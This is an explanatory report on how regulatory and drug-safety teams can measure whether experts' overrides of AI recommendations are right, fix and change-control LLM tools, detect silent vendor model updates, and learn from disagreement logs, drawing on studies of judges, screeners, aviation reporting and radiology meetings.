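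The researchers first had to separate skill from leniency. A judge who releases more people will see more of them miss court or get arrested again, even if that judge predicts behaviour as well as the algorithm. So they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

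The judge had detained some of those low-scoring people, so their outcomes were missing. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants, though some released more of them. Angelova and colleagues could therefore extrapolate from the misconduct rates under different judges to what would have happened if everyone below a given score had been released. Assuming the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, without relying on random assignment, showed only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

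By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Overrides raised the rate of misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, at the judges' existing release rates. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by tossing a coin to decide which recommendations to override.

The better and weaker judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so override rates did not identify the better judges. The groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug or alcohol problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another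 defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

The method assumes that the extrapolation is accurate and that judges pursue only their legal aim of preventing misconduct. Angelova and colleagues tested both assumptions in several ways and got similar results. But the sample included only 62 judges, and the tool added up points for things like age and past convictions, which is very different from a language model reading a case report.

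Newer research is more favourable to judges. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on AI in courts, including the first randomised field trial of a risk tool with real judges, which had a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the tool's recommendation followed it 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it. A 2025 analysis of that setting by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone misclassified more people than the judges alone, because it was needlessly harsh. The 90% figure therefore describes one tool in one city. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is still little evidence on when judges' overrides help.

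### Screeners, advisers and inspectors

Experts can do well when the machine has bad data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a risk score. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that the tool had miscalculated inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, but screeners could look up the correct records and draw on long experience from before the tool arrived.

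This is the most encouraging result for regulatory teams, and it might carry over to their work. An assessor who can open the hospital letter can catch an error the AI made because it never received the letter. But the result is about which scores the screeners followed, and doesn't show how the children fared afterwards.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) looked for expertise in a different way, using records from a randomised trial of college advising at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk. About half of the trial's 1,037 students received the extra advising. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with them and recorded which of 20 listed interventions they used, such as suggesting a change of schedule or career counselling.

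The test roughly compares students who look the same in the data an algorithm could use. If the advisers' choice of intervention is still related to how those students later did, the advisers may have known something the data didn't show. Five kinds of intervention passed this test. They made up about two-thirds of all interventions, which were therefore plausibly the work of expert judgment. The advisers' notes also supported this, with remarks on students' money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances.

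Passing the test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it, and Schechtman and colleagues show that observational data alone cannot. If they ran the test on all 20 interventions, about one would also pass by chance at the 5% level they used. More importantly for overrides, the software's past predictions were unavailable, so nobody can tell when an adviser went against it. The study supports the view that experts use information an algorithm lacks, but it doesn't measure what happens when the two conflict.

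The closest setting to a regulator is a government inspections department, where Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) evaluated a pilot of two algorithms, one simple and one more sophisticated, in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*. Both predicted substantially better than the department's existing practice. Inspectors often overrode the recommendations, partly to serve other aims of the organisation, and did not improve outcomes by doing so. Those aims may give an inspector good reasons to visit a site that the algorithm ranks low, but a study that measures only the predicted outcome will count that visit as a mistake.

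Overrides may also help in some parts of the work and do harm in others. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a 2020 field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations and profitability fell by 5.8%. But the overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, probably because the tool had little history to learn from. By the same reasoning, a drug-safety expert's overrides may be more useful for a new drug than for one with 20 years of reports.

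*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion using a theoretical model in which a person sets a fixed limit on an algorithm's decisions, such as a maximum price. If the algorithm approaches the best decision as its data grow, the limit usually adds nothing once there are enough data. The limit can help when the algorithm lacks knowledge of the field, uses the wrong kind of model or receives corrupted data. A drug-safety team could test this on its own records by checking whether overrides coded "AI lacked information" turn out right more often than those coded "same facts, different judgment".

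### Four ways to recover the missing outcomes

A team can reduce verification bias in several ways, and each rests on assumptions of its own.

| Method | What the team learns | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Random second review | How often the AI and the expert differ from an independent reader | The reader is usually right and doesn't share their blind spots |
| Parallel running | Every disagreement, including those the expert would have dropped | Neither answer influences the other, and someone later checks which was right |
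| Following overridden recommendations to their outcome | How often the AI was right when the expert overruled it | An outcome exists, and the cases without one are not unusual |
| Comparing reviewers who get similar cases at random | Whose overrides turn out better | Assignment really is random, and the reviewers have the same goal |

Random second review needs the fewest resources, and the samples of disputed and agreed reports already provide it. But it measures only agreement with another expert, who may repeat the first one's mistake, as in the dark-urine case.

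Parallel running alone doesn't remove verification bias, because the team still acts on only one answer in each dispute and may never learn what would have happened if it had acted on the other.

Following up a random sample of overridden recommendations deals with the bias most directly. Each month the invented team could take 50 of the 140 reports where the expert overruled the AI's "serious" rating, and ask the hospital or the reporter for the missing facts. The team would expect to find that about 15 of the 50 were serious. The 95% confidence interval for the share of serious reports would be 19% to 44%, or about 27 to 61 of the 140, which is precise enough to show that the overrides are letting serious reports through.

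Unanswered letters are the main weakness of this method. Suppose only 30 of the 50 reporters reply, and nine of their cases prove serious. The share among all 50 could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the other 20 cases were serious, to 58%, if all of them were. Using 30% assumes that serious cases are equally common among reporters who reply and those who don't. A second letter or a phone call will usually improve the estimate more than a larger sample would.

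This method works for reports because asking for facts harms nobody. It works less well for filings, because a company can't file a change under a category it believes is wrong just to see whether the agency objects.

A team can compare its assessors using the same logic as the bail study. If the software assigns reports at random, any large difference between two assessors' results comes from the assessors and not from their cases. Most teams are too small to learn much this way. If four assessors each handle 1,000 reports, an error rate of 2.3% means about 23 errors each, and an assessor with 17 errors could still be as good as one with 29. This assumes that every report is adjudicated. A team that checks only some decisions would need the kind of extrapolation used for the judges, and four assessors are too few for that. A simple comparison is also fair only if the assessors are equally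 cautious. An assessor who calls more reports serious will raise more false alarms and miss fewer serious cases without being any better or worse at telling serious reports from the rest.

To test whether the AI's advice itself helps, a team has to choose what to randomise. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise single decisions, individual decision-makers or whole groups of them. Randomising single reports is easiest and needs the fewest people. But assessors may carry habits learned from the AI into the reports they judge without it, which would make its influence look smaller than it is. Randomising by assessor avoids that, as long as assessors in the two groups don't discuss cases. Either way, the trial should run long enough to show whether the effect changes as people get used to the tool.

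### No field study from regulatory affairs

None of these field studies followed people who classify adverse-event reports or manufacturing changes, or who prepare filings. The closest is the inspections pilot, which tested predictions about where to send inspectors. The others come from courts, a hotline, a university and a shop counter. Drug-safety researchers have measured how well experts agree with each other and with language models. These measurements are useful, but they don't show what happened to the patient or the filing after an expert overruled the AI.

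These studies don't provide a figure that a regulatory team could adopt as its own. None of them measured what share of such a team's overrides are right, or whether a few assessors do much better than the rest, as a few judges did. A company could answer the first question for its own reports with a few months of follow-up letters. The second would probably require several companies or an agency willing to pool their records, because no one team has enough assessors.

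## Changing the AI tool without making it worse

The invented team knows that the AI was wrong in 149 of the month's 200 disputes, and it has traced some of those errors to their causes. Asking whoever maintains the model for a better one wouldn't fix all 149. A better model wouldn't have helped with the man who fainted, for example, because the intake step would still have dropped his hospital letter.

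### Start with the fix that is easiest to undo

The cause of an error narrows the choice of fix. If several fixes would work, the team should start with the one that takes the least work and is easiest to reverse. The table lists fixes roughly in that order.

| Fix | When it fits | Main cost | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the source documents | The AI lacks an attachment or uses a superseded guideline | Finding every affected document | Restore the old set |
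| Change the prompt | The AI ignores part of a rule | Testing | Restore the old prompt |
| Move a threshold | The AI ranks reports sensibly but draws the line in the wrong place | More errors of the other kind | Reset it |
| Send a class of cases to experts | The AI does badly on one language or product | Six minutes a report | Return the cases to the AI |
| Retrain the model | The error survives every reasonable prompt, and the team has enough reliable labels | Weeks of work and a full retest | Restore the old model, if someone kept it |
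| Withdraw the tool | The errors do serious harm and nobody can contain them | 400 expert hours a month instead of 67 | Reinstate it after a full retest |

Urgent cases need a different order of steps. If the AI is missing deaths in reports written in Polish, the team should send all Polish reports to experts that day and look afterwards for a fix that takes less of the experts' time.

Even easy fixes need testing. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, notes that new documents in a tool's search collection can change its answers without any change to the software's code. Changes to prompts can also make a tool worse. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tried five prompt versions on two small language models, with 30 cases for each of three tasks. Stricter instructions about the output format helped both models extract data.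 But when Commey added general rules to the user's message, one model passed only 9 of 30 cases on a task that required cited answers, down from 26. The test was small, and larger models may be less affected, but the added rules were ordinary advice that anyone might put in a prompt.

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. Requiring higher confidence before the AI classifies a report as serious might remove 50 of its 98 false alarms. If a missed serious report is as bad as nine false alarms, as in the earlier examples, the change is worthwhile only if the AI misses no more than five of the serious reports it now catches. A threshold can also be set below which the AI gives no answer. Under draft Annex 22, companies should consider having a model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

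### When a vendor owns the model

A team that rents its model usually can't retrain it. It can still correct the input, send some cases to experts and stop using the tool, and it can often change the prompt and the threshold. For anything else it depends on the vendor, who can do little with a complaint that the AI "gets hospital stays wrong". A useful fault report contains:

- the exact input, with patient details replaced by invented ones, after checking that the fault still occurs;
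- the full prompt, the settings and any documents the tool retrieved;
- the model identifier and the time of the run, with the time zone;
- the original output, the correct answer and the wording of the rule behind it;
- the number of repeat runs and how many went wrong;
- the most similar input that gets the right answer.

The last item often saves the vendor the most time. Suppose the AI labels a report non-serious in 17 of 20 runs when the wording is "kept in until morning", but serious in all 20 when it is "hospitalised overnight". The vendor can then reproduce the fault in minutes and see that it involves informal descriptions of a hospital stay.

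CIOMS recommends a simple way to report problems, ideally followed by an acknowledgement, updates on the investigation and any necessary change to the system. A team can write these steps into its contract with the vendor. It should send the vendor a few examples of each fault and keep the rest of its adjudicated cases private. If the vendor tunes the model on all the cases, the team can no longer use them to tell whether the fault is fixed or the model has only learned those cases.

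### Why raw overrides make poor training labels

Retraining requires examples with correct answers, but the experts' answers in an override log are not always correct. In the invented month, experts working unaided disagreed with the AI's label 200 times, and 51 of their answers (about 26%) were wrong.

Those errors also follow a pattern, which makes them more harmful than random ones. Of the 42 serious reports that experts missed, 24 depended on the criterion hidden on their screen. The AI classified those 24 correctly, but training it on the experts' answers would teach it to miss similar reports.

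Assessors sometimes override the AI for reasons unrelated to whether its answer was right. They may hold a case because the laboratory is closed, or choose "probable" out of habit. Acceptances are no more reliable as training data. When experts see the AI's label first, they accept 80 labels they would otherwise have disputed, and training a model on those acceptances treats all 80 labels as correct. CIOMS describes a related vicious circle, in which AI-generated information enters the reference standard for the next model because nobody disclosed its source.

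Singh and colleagues would therefore treat each of their five override types differently. When an override reveals a missing fact, they would improve the system's input, and when it reflects a local protocol, they would add that protocol to the system's context. They would discard workflow overrides. A genuine difference of judgment would directly change which recommendation the system prefers, while an override caused by lack of skill would mainly inform a separate estimate of the clinician's capability.

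### Suppression bias

Singh and colleagues use the term suppression bias for the systematic loss of recommendations that are correct but difficult to carry out. In their heart-failure example, 35 of 50 clinicians override a sound recommendation because they doubt their own skill. A naive system counts 35 votes against 15, classifies the recommendation as poor and stops making it.

Their remedy is to train two models together. One learns which recommendation is best, and the other estimates each clinician's capability in each field, written κ, on a scale from 0 to 1. A clinician's response then counts with a weight of

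β₀ + β₁κ

where β₀ is what everybody's response is worth and β₁ is the extra weight for skill. The system alternates between the two models. It holds the first fixed while it estimates capability, then holds capability fixed while it updates the first.

A simplified calculation shows that the remedy depends on these weights. The responses are treated as votes. The 35 clinicians who overrode the recommendation have a capability of 0.2, as in Singh and colleagues, and the 15 who accepted it have an invented capability of 0.9. If β₀ and β₁ are both 1, the overrides still win by 42 to 28.5. If β₁ is 5 instead, the acceptances win by 82.5 to 70. The correct recommendation prevails only if β₁ is more than about three times β₀.

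Estimating clinicians' capability is harder than weighting by it. The system scores clinicians by how well its current estimate of good treatment predicts what they do, so an expert who correctly sees that the AI is wrong may look unskilled. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and would check the finished model against patient outcomes kept out of the training, rejecting it if the actions it recommends are associated with worse outcomes. They also warn that if the most capable clinicians share a bad habit, the weighting will amplify it.

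Singh and colleagues had not reported testing this remedy when they published it in April 2026. They suggest, at a minimum, weighting overrides by a rough measure of skill, such as experience or past performance, and checking whether the AI's recommendations drift towards simpler actions. A drug-safety team with a few hundred disputes a month could take a more direct approach and train the AI only on adjudicated answers, whatever their source.

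Suppression is also hard to notice afterwards. Once the AI stops making a recommendation, nobody can override it, so the log will contain no evidence that dropping it was a mistake. If the invented team's AI learned to call reports of dark urine non-serious, its output would match the experts' judgments and their faulty screen. Disagreements would fall, and the tool would appear to have improved. Singh and colleagues propose catching this by periodically bringing back recommendations the system has stopped making and testing them on cases kept aside. The sample of agreed cases would also help if it is large enough to include some of the affected reports.

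### A better score on the disputes and a worse tool

Suppose the team keeps the same model but revises the prompt, then reruns the AI on the 200 adjudicated disputes. The new prompt corrects 70 of the 149 errors but introduces errors in 10 of the 51 answers that were correct. That is a net gain of 60 correct answers, and many teams would release the prompt at this point.

The team also reruns the AI with the new prompt on its random sample of 380 agreed reports. The new prompt makes eight correct answers wrong and corrects none of the four errors. The sample is a tenth of the 3,800 agreed reports, which suggests that the new prompt would make about 80 correct answers wrong across the full set.

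| | Disputed reports (200) | Agreed sample (380) | All agreed reports (3,800, estimated) | Whole month (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Correct answers broken | 10 | 8 | 80 | 90 |
| Net change | +60 | −8 | −80 | −20 |

The AI's errors would rise from about 189 a month to about 209.

Disputed reports are a misleading test because the AI was wrong on three-quarters of them, so changing its answers usually looks like progress. An AI that reversed all its labels would correct 149 disputed reports and get 51 wrong that it previously had right, for a net gain of 98. It would also get about 3,760 of the 3,800 agreed reports wrong.

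The estimated loss of 20 is uncertain because it depends on only eight reports. The 95% confidence interval for the share of agreed reports that the prompt breaks is about 0.9% to 4.1%, or 35 to 156 new errors, so the net effect could range from a gain of 25 to a loss of 96. The sample also contained only four errors to fix, so the prompt may be fixing some of the roughly 36 errors outside it. The results show that the gain of 60 was not real, but they don't prove that the new prompt is worse.

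The team can remove most of this uncertainty with little work. Only reports whose label changes can affect the comparison, and software can find those by running the new prompt on all 3,800 agreed reports. If about 80 labels change, two adjudicators can read those reports in 16 hours. The team should also rerun the old prompt, because some labels may change between runs even when the prompt stays the same.

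Before it decides, the team also has to count the labels that changed to serious separately from those that changed to non-serious. If a missed serious report again counts as much as nine false alarms, the same estimated counts could mean a gain equivalent to avoiding 380 false alarms, provided the prompt mostly caught missed serious reports and its new errors were mostly false alarms. They could also mean a loss equivalent to adding 740 false alarms, if the prompt mostly corrected false alarms and its new errors were mostly missed serious reports.

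### Controlling a change

Under draft Annex 22, a company puts the tested model, the system around it and the whole process under change control before using them. It evaluates every later change to decide whether the model needs a retest, and must fully justify not retesting. The draft is meant for manufacturing, but the principle suits drug safety too. For the invented team, even the repaired tick box is a relevant change, because it will change the experts' answers and therefore the usual rate of disagreement.

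A change to the AI could go through five steps:

1. Write down the fault, the proposed change and the result that would justify release.
2. Run the old and new versions several times on a fixed test set.
3. Run both on fresh cases that nobody used for tuning.
4. Have someone other than the author of the change approve it.
5. Release it, sample its output more closely, and go back if it crosses a limit set in advance.

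The fixed test set needs ordinary cases as well as disputes. The team could use its 200 disputed and 380 agreed reports, counting each agreed report ten times so that the total represents a normal month. It should also add past faults, such as the fainting case with its hospital letter. CIOMS gives the example of a company that checks known pairs of inputs and correct outputs whenever the system changes.

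An overall score can still hide worse performance on one group of reports, while results for single cases may change by chance. *CASPER* (2026) cites Ma and colleagues, who argue for also checking whether performance has worsened in groups of similar cases. For the invented team, a group might be reports in one language or reports that are serious only because they are medically important. CIOMS also warns that the AI's positive answers will look more reliable than they are if the sought-after cases are more common in the test set than in real life.

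Fresh cases matter because people tune prompts by trial and error. If someone tries 20 useless variations, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, at least one will pass about 64% of the time. Draft Annex 22 therefore requires companies to keep test data away from the people who develop the model, and to record which data they used for testing, when and how many times. The invented team could freeze the prompt and then test it on the following month's reports.

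During that month, the new version can run in what Shahid and colleagues call shadow mode, labelling live reports without affecting any decision. After release, the team might raise its random sample of unaided judgments from 10% to 20% for two months, which would take 40 extra hours a month.

The team also has to keep the old prompt, settings and model version, and check that it can switch back to them, in case a change has to be reversed. Switching back also brings back the old errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared versions of language models that grade how well documents match a search. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct answers, but moving back lost 21.8% of the newer one's. Switching back doesn't correct decisions already made, so the team should list the reports that the two versions label differently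 and first recheck those it closed as non-serious.

### Updates the vendor doesn't announce

Change control works only if the team knows that something has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) list what a provider can change without telling its customers, including the model, hidden instructions, safety filters, document search and the rules that route each request to a particular model. For example, DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" available from May 2024 while moving the service behind it through several versions.

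All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or otherwise versioned model names. Only two published a central list showing which version each general name pointed to, and none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one described in its safety documents. One person scored the providers, and a co-author checked the evidence. Setting the temperature to zero reduces variation within one version but doesn't stop the provider from replacing that version.

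Researchers outside the provider can sometimes detect when a hosted model changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 likely changes. Of those, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose users might expect more stability. The researchers had no independent record of real changes to check their results against, so they set a high threshold for flagging one.

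An upgrade that improves the average can still break particular answers. In the study of search grading, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but got 5.7% of the older model's correct answers wrong. Specialists call such cases negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether signals available when the model answers could predict these flips, and found no universal predictor. A team therefore can't rely on such signals to find the answers an update will break, and has to rerun its test set.

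Stating requirements explicitly in the prompt offers some protection when the model changes. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) followed six versions of two model families and found deterioration in 22.9% of cases. Requirements left out of the prompt were almost twice as likely as stated ones to deteriorate sharply. After one minor update, a model became 14% less likely to mention customer support information when not asked to. A drug-safety team should therefore write all six seriousness criteria into the prompt, even if the current model applies them without being told.

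The team can also request a dated version by name, record the version with every output and ask in the contract for notice of changes. Every day, it can run a small set of fixed reports through the tool, preferably borderline ones. If the AI calls a borderline report serious in 10 of 20 runs one week and in 18 of 20 the next, something has probably changed, whereas a report of a death would get the same label both times. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses borderline inputs in a similar way and puts the cost at a thirtieth of that of comparable methods. The check shows only that the tool has changed, so the team should run the full test set after an alarm.

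*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers write down how the model is allowed to behave, test it by type of risk and block any update that falls short. This works if the vendor releases dated versions and the team can decline a new one. If the vendor replaces the model for everyone at once, the team can only send the work to experts until the new version passes. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine providers restricted benchmarking in their terms, or banned competitive use in ways that might discourage outside testing, so a team should check that it has the right to test before signing a contract.

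### Continuous learning or locked versions

Some AI systems keep learning from feedback while in use. The argument for this is that the work keeps changing, so an unchanging model gradually becomes outdated. A locked system would repeat an error until the next release, while one that learned from each correction could stop within days.

Locking each version of the model lets a team test the version that people will use. If the model changes every day, the version in use is no longer the one that passed the test, and an investigator may be unable to rerun the version that gave a disputed answer. Because adjudication takes weeks, continuous learning also trains the model on feedback that nobody has reviewed, so it learns from the experts' mistakes before anyone has found them.

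Draft Annex 22 rules out continuous learning in critical manufacturing uses, although EMA has been reconsidering the draft's restrictions. In drug safety, CIOMS accepts the possibility of continuous learning. It suggests that automatic detection of changes in the model could trigger fresh validation, and that a company may need written criteria for putting the system back into use. Locked models need maintenance too, and CIOMS calls for controlled periodic retraining of systems that use machine learning.

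One compromise is a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes in advance the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what benefits and risks it expects. It could then retrain the tool every quarter under a method it had already justified. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts described these plans for software in medical devices, and CIOMS thinks the principles might carry over to drug safety.

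Locked versions with planned updates are a better choice for the invented team than continuous learning. Singh and colleagues want systems to learn from overrides, but they prefer periodic retraining in the early stages because it is more stable, and they propose monthly updates to the model that ranks recommendations. Continuous learning suits tasks where the correct answer is known soon and for nearly every case, but in drug safety it is often not known until months later, if ever.

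## Making the team learn from what it finds

The team in the invented example traced 24 of its 42 missed serious reports to a hidden tick box and put the box back. A team has learned from a finding only when it has changed how it works and the fault recurs less often. The change may be to a procedure, a training case, a written interpretation of a rule, or the division of work between people and the AI, but an email asking everyone to take more care doesn't count.

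### Correcting an action or questioning the rule

Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, used a thermostat to explain two kinds of learning. A thermostat set to 68°F turns on the heat when the room gets colder than that. Argyris called this single-loop learning, because it corrects the temperature without changing the setting. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether 68°F was the right setting. He thought most learning in organisations was single-loop, and that quality-control systems were designed for it.

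The repair of the tick box was single-loop learning, because the procedure behind the screen was right and nobody had to question it.

Another of the 42 reports required double-loop learning. It arrived on 16 September and concerned a 71-year-old woman in hospital for a planned hip replacement. She became confused after starting a new painkiller, and her doctors kept her in for three extra days. The AI classified the report as serious. The expert classified it as non-serious, noting "already in hospital for surgery", and a second expert agreed. Both experts were following a 2019 work instruction that told assessors to count a hospital stay only if the reaction had caused the admission. Its author had wanted to stop assessors from treating every inpatient's reaction as serious. But a reaction that prolongs a hospital stay also counts as serious, so the instruction was wrong, and following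 it more carefully would have produced more errors.

The investigator searches September's reports and finds 11 that were serious only because the reaction had prolonged a hospital stay. Experts had missed seven of them. The other four had gone to an assessor who thought the instruction was wrong and had ignored it for two years without telling anyone. The assessor and the AI both called those four serious, so they never appeared in the log as disagreements.

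Argyris argued that errors are much harder to find and correct when doing so means questioning a policy or getting somebody into trouble. The executives of one newspaper he advised competed fiercely with each other and believed that a better financial information system would help. A year after they installed it, some errors were gone, but the system hid the more difficult ones. A disagreement log can also hide difficult errors if the team files a bad rule under "same facts, different judgment" every month.

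### Who does what, and when

The log needs one owner, with a deputy and time set aside for the job. The owner should be neither the assessors' line manager nor the person responsible for the AI tool, since both have an interest in what the log contains. The owner makes sure that every case reaches somebody who can decide whether the assessor or the AI tool was right, but doesn't make that decision.

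| When | Who | What they do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, one hour | Log owner | Sort about 50 new disagreements | A next step and a name for each |
| Monthly, one hour | Log owner, four assessors, someone who runs the AI tool | Discuss about five adjudicated cases, without names | A change with an owner and a date, or a reason for changing nothing |
| Quarterly, two hours | Log owner, head of the team, quality manager | Review patterns, overdue actions and rules that led experts into error | Rules to rewrite, or work to reassign |
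| Within 30 days of each disagreement | Log owner | Reply to the person who recorded it | The verdict and what changed, or the current status |

This takes about 15 hours a month, including a minute for each of 200 replies, on top of the 40 hours for full reviews.

The scoring table identifies the dangerous cases before the weekly sort. At the sort, the owner looks for patterns that individual scores can't show, such as a third dispute that week about patients who were already in hospital. Disputes that an earlier case has settled can be closed with a link to that case.

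The monthly meeting should include cases where the AI was right as well as cases where the expert was, or assessors will spend it complaining about the software. Assessors learn more if they judge each case before they hear the verdict. The team can also use the quarterly review to reassign work. For example, if both the AI and the general assessors do badly on reports about newborns, the team can send all of those reports to a colleague with paediatric experience.

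A useful reply gives the assessor the verdict, the reason and anything the team changed. If adjudicators couldn't determine who was right, or nobody has reviewed the case yet, the reply says so. An assessor who records 20 disagreements and hears nothing back has little reason to record the next one carefully.

### Turning a case into a precedent

The team records its reasoning in the hip-replacement case as a short precedent that assessors can look up by question, product and criterion. Without that record, the next assessor who handles a prolonged hospital stay may start the same argument again.

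| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Is a reaction serious if the patient was already in hospital? |
| Answer | Yes, if it prolonged the stay |
| Deciding fact | Confusion delayed discharge by three days |
| What would change the answer | Discharge as planned, and no other criterion met |
| Rule | Seriousness procedure, version 5 |
| Basis | Two blind adjudicators agreed |
| Status | Current; review by 2 November 2028 |

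The fourth entry limits which cases the precedent applies to. Without it, an assessor who searches for "already in hospital" might classify every inpatient's reaction as serious, which is the mistake the 2019 instruction was meant to prevent.

When a rule changes, the software should suspend every precedent that cites the old version until somebody has checked it against the new version and renewed, rewritten or withdrawn it. The team should keep withdrawn precedents, because an investigator looking at a decision from 2026 needs to know how the team understood the rule then. Reviewing each precedent on its review date catches those that have gone out of date for other reasons, such as new medical knowledge.

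If adjudicators found both answers defensible, the team may still pick one as a precedent so that similar cases are treated alike, but it should label the choice as a convention. Otherwise people will later count departures from it as errors. The team should also think carefully before giving its precedents to the AI. Precedents may improve the AI's answers, but a wrong one would lead the AI and the experts to make the same mistake, and no disagreement would reveal it.

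### Learning meetings in radiology

British radiologists have long met to discuss findings that one of them missed and another saw. The British Institute of Radiology (2021) puts the average error rate in radiology at 3% to 5% of cases. It also explains that the Royal College of Radiologists changed the meetings' name from "discrepancy meetings" to "radiology events and learning meetings" to move the emphasis away from blame. In its published standards, the college calls for at least six meetings a year and expects each radiologist to attend half of them and contribute a case.

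The Royal College of Radiologists' consultation draft, *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026), adds a framework for AI. It sorts events into seven types, including a radiologist rightly overriding the AI, wrongly overriding it, and missing a finding that the AI then caught. Each AI tool would have a lead who reviews its cases at least quarterly and can propose suspending the tool. Hospitals would send anonymised cases to a searchable national library so that departments could learn from faults that others had found.

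The draft strictly separates these meetings from investigations of individuals. The organiser can't also be the department's governance lead, and nobody may record the meeting or use its records for complaints or performance management. Faults in the system can still be reported to management, but without names. Whoever submits a case gets a prompt acknowledgement, and the department circulates the lessons after the meeting.

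A drug company can't copy this separation in full, because it has to investigate deviations and show inspectors the results. It can keep the named case record for that purpose and remove the names before the monthly meeting, but with only four assessors, everyone will probably guess whose case it is.

Counting meetings and attendance doesn't show whether radiologists who attend miss fewer tumours afterwards. In its audit template, the college at least asks departments to name someone responsible for introducing change.

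### Confidential reporting in aviation

American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, describes the system in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). It set up the programme in 1975 and soon handed the reports to NASA because people would be more willing to write to a third party. Each report has a strip with the sender's identity, which NASA stamps and returns as a receipt, normally without keeping a copy. NASA also removes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved.

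The FAA doesn't use these reports in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
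- the person reported it to NASA within ten days.

*CALLBACK*, the newsletter of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, reports that the programme now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. These numbers show that people trust the system enough to use it, but not how many accidents it has prevented. Its analysts include retired controllers and mechanics, as well as active and retired pilots, who understand what the reports describe.

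Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, found that safety data had shown repeated close encounters there, but the FAA had neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted in time (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*). Several reporting systems had captured thousands of these encounters, but the FAA mostly reviewed them one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, according to the Washington Examiner's report on the investigators' presentation (*NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*). Investigators also said that staff feared retaliation, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad.

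Before the collision, an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing. A working group then recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. To prevent this kind of failure, the invented team uses its quarterly review to look for patterns and check what happened to earlier recommendations.

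A small drug-safety team can't offer its assessors the anonymity NASA provides, but it can protect them on the same terms. The company would promise in writing not to discipline anyone for honestly overriding the AI, even if the override proves wrong, as long as they recorded it and their reason at the time. As in aviation, the promise would not cover deliberate falsification. Assessors also need a channel outside the department for reporting managers who pressure them to accept the AI's labels.

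### Do incident systems collect too much?

Hospitals adopted incident reporting partly because it had worked in aviation. Macrae (2015) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that they copied the collection of reports but not the investigations that made the reports useful: "we collect too much and do too little". Patient falls accounted for about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the national database for England and Wales, and most of those reports added little new information. Many systems gave staff hardly any feedback. Macrae also describes people who fix a problem locally and never report it, much like the assessor who ignored the 2019 instruction.

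He wants hospitals to collect fewer reports, select the serious or surprising ones, and have an independent team investigate them. In his view, many similar reports suggest that an organisation is good at reporting but isn't learning from the reports.

In *Opportunities for incident reporting*, Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens replied that large collections of reports can still be useful. Their group had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from primary care and developed a method for drawing lessons from them. They agreed with Macrae that collecting more reports is not a goal in itself, but saw value in seeking reports from particular professions or fields. In *Patient safety's missing link*, Hibbert, Healey and colleagues (2016) similarly thought that large systems were uniquely placed to draw attention to risks, but said that health care had concentrated on reporting incidents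 instead of responding to them.

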